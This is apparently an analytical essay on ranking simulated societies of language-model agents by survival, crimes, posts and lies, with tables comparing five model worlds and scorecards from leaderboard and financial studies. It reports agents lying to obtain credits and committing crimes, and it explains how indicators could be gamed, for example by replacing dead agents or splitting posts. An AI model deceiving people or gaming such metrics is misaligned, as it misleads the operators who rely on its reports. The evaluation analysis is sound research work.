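The evolved rules fell from first to last. Their high score in the original game was justified. The Overseer's removals fixed survival at a third, and there was little conflict to reduce, so the only way to raise the score much was to make the players richer, which meant contributing. But a rule such as "contribute if the multiplier is above 1" would have earned the same score, so the search did not favor such rules over the ones that evolved.

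The evolved rules' score rose slightly, from 0.470 to 0.477, even though the players' income fell by half, because the benchmark for productivity fell too. An operator who monitored only that score would have missed the failure, which shows up only in comparison with the other groups. If productivity were defined as it is in the paper's main text, as how much of the pool the agents use, the evolved rules would have stayed in first place even in that comparison.

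This is weaker evidence for voting than it may seem. Groups with no rules also beat the evolved rules at 0.75, so the benefit came from being free to respond to the new game. The voting groups' lead over groups with no rules was small (p = 0.037), and Niranjani and colleagues note that it wouldn't remain significant after correcting for their 18 comparisons. The voting groups also still wasted tokens. A group that contributed nothing would have scored 0.60.

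Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the evolved rules' original success to punishment, which no self-governing group in 30 runs wrote into its rules. But agents under the evolved rules hardly punished anyone. They may have contributed because they feared punishment, or because the first rule told them to. Running the game without the punishment rule would help show which.

Before publishing a formula, a ranker can similarly ask how a developer could improve the score on each indicator without improving the society. In *Emergence World*, survival means the number of agents alive at the end, and agents can vote to create new ones, so a society could raise its survival score by replacing dead agents on the last day. A program reviews blog articles for quality but not billboard notes, so splitting one article into ten notes would raise the number of posts. Penalising theft could encourage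 fraud. Most of Claude's verified lies were pleas for credits, and none counts as a crime. Nobody trained these agents on the indicators, but a developer who wanted a low crime count might be content with agents that lie instead of stealing.

The best defence is to test the leading societies under conditions that the developers didn't know in advance, and to publish some outcomes without including them in the formula. Niranjani and colleagues suggest using a search to write the first version of a society's rules, then letting the agents amend them when conditions change.

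### A report on the five worlds

A useful report begins with the decision it serves, because the decision determines which outcomes and limits make sense. Suppose an operator wants a group of ten agents to run unattended for 15 days and write for the public. The operator treats an agent's death as an outage and will accept at most five deaths and 100 crimes.

| World | Alive | Crimes | Posts | Lies | Agent-days | Crimes, posts and lies per agent-day | Limits passed |
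|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 249 | 18 | 150 | 0; 1.7; 0.12 | Both |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 281 | 5 | 150 | 4.6; 1.9; 0.03 | Deaths only |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 (or 237) | 360 | 12 | about 122 | 2.9 (or 1.9); 3.0; 0.10 | Neither |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 | at most 70 | at least 0.03; at least 0.17; 0 | Crimes only |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 18 | 4 | about 40 | 4.6; 0.5; 0.10 | Neither |

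Both crime counts for the Mixed world exceed the limit, so the disagreement between them doesn't affect this decision.

On survivors, crimes and posts, Claude ranks above Grok and GPT-5-mini whatever the weights. The order of the other eight pairs depends on the weights. The next table gives the order at equal weights, using min-max scores, and the weight on one outcome at which it reverses if the other two split the remaining weight equally. The last column shows the same trade-off without scaling the outcomes.

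| Order at equal weights | Reverses if | What someone who reverses it must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude above Gemini | Posts exceed 84% | 32 more posts outweigh 683 more crimes |
| Claude above Mixed | Posts exceed 66% | 111 more posts outweigh 7 more deaths and 352 more crimes |
| Mixed above Gemini | Survivors exceed 34% | 7 more survivors outweigh 331 more crimes and 79 fewer posts |
| Gemini above Grok | Crimes exceed 55% | 500 fewer crimes outweigh 10 more deaths and 263 fewer posts |
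| Gemini above GPT-5-mini | Crimes exceed 47% | 681 fewer crimes outweigh 10 more deaths and 269 fewer posts |
| Mixed above Grok | Crimes exceed 72% | 169 fewer crimes outweigh 3 more deaths and 342 fewer posts |
| Mixed above GPT-5-mini | Crimes exceed 56% | 350 fewer crimes outweigh 3 more deaths and 348 fewer posts |
| GPT-5-mini above Grok | Posts exceed 88% | 6 more posts outweigh 181 more crimes |

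The last column is the easiest to debate. Someone would have to think one post outweighs 21 crimes to rank Gemini above Claude.

Lies are in the first table but not the second, because adding them would leave the ranking of every pair undecided. Claude would still rank above Gemini unless a lie was about as bad as 50 crimes.

The report must also state that each world has only one published run, so nobody can calculate how often a Claude society would exceed either limit.

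A fair verdict for this operator would be "We recommend choosing the Claude group, the only one within both limits, and checking what its agents say about money against the ledger. One run is too few to rule out a collapse." An operator with a different purpose would need new limits and perhaps new outcomes, but could reuse most of the numbers.

### What a leaderboard and a financial scorecard add

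Huang's procedure for leaderboards asks for some things that this report lacks. Anyone who claims that one agent is better than another must state which tasks the claim covers, who or what judged success, how uncertain the difference is, and how large a difference has to be to matter. Huang uses two percentage points. Each pair then gets the first of these labels that applies:

- **Unsupported:** one of the agents has no results on some of the tasks.
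- **Verifier-sensitive:** experts and an automatic judge pick different winners.
- **Underpowered:** the difference is too small or too uncertain.
- **Target-sensitive:** a different mix of tasks changes the winner, or changes the gap by more than the margin.
- **Stable:** none of these problems applies.

Huang applied the labels to the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and asked whether their order would hold if every code repository counted equally. Of the 45 pairs of entries, 39 were underpowered, one was target-sensitive and five were stable. Under a stricter test that treated all 45 as one set of comparisons, none was settled. On another benchmark, the choice of judge changed which model came first. Experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, ranked GPT-4o first.

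Among the five worlds, a comparison of inequality is unsupported for the two in which everyone died. The ranking of Mixed and Gemini is verifier-sensitive, because Mixed leads at equal weights on the logged crimes but Gemini leads on the classifier's unaudited totals. No pair can be called stable, because one run gives no measure of uncertainty.

Huang also calculates how far the weights would have to move to reverse the order of a pair. Those weights apply to tasks that are all scored for success, so the procedure doesn't measure how much success makes up for harm. Huang recommends reporting cost and speed separately instead of hiding them in one ranking, and the same advice applies to crimes and deaths.

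*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) comes closer to ranking societies. It puts groups of agents into a bank run, a debt that lenders can refuse to renew, and a crowdfunding campaign. In the bank run, 15 depositors choose each round whether to withdraw. The bank can survive if enough of them leave their money in, but 77% of banks failed when depositors had no way to coordinate.

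Fu and colleagues compared this baseline with three ways for agents to commit themselves: payment for staying, an unpaid agreement organised by the bank or borrower, and a coalition that the participants form themselves. Their scorecard has six parts. The table gives the figures that they report or that follow from their published averages, with higher numbers better:

| Part | Baseline | Payment | Agreement | Coalition |
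|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Success rate | 39% | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Payoff to the bank, borrower or founder | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Consistency across seven models | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Welfare in the worst of the three settings | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Early participation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Agreements and coalitions each beat the baseline on every measure except consistency, so neither dominates it. The baseline is the most consistent because most models fail there, and similar results count as consistent even when they are failures. Early participation is also an odd measure, because it is a means of preventing failure and the baseline automatically scores zero on it. Dropping both measures would leave four outcomes that an operator might care about, and agreements and coalitions would then each dominate the baseline.

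The choice between those two depends on the decision being made. Coalitions have higher welfare overall, but their worst result is 0.56, in the debt setting, while the worst for agreements is 0.62, in the bank run. For a lender, only the debt results are relevant, and agreements lead there by 0.63 to 0.56. Even that lead is uncertain, because each model had only five runs in each setting. When all five runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 57%, according to the interval that Fu and colleagues publish beside the result.
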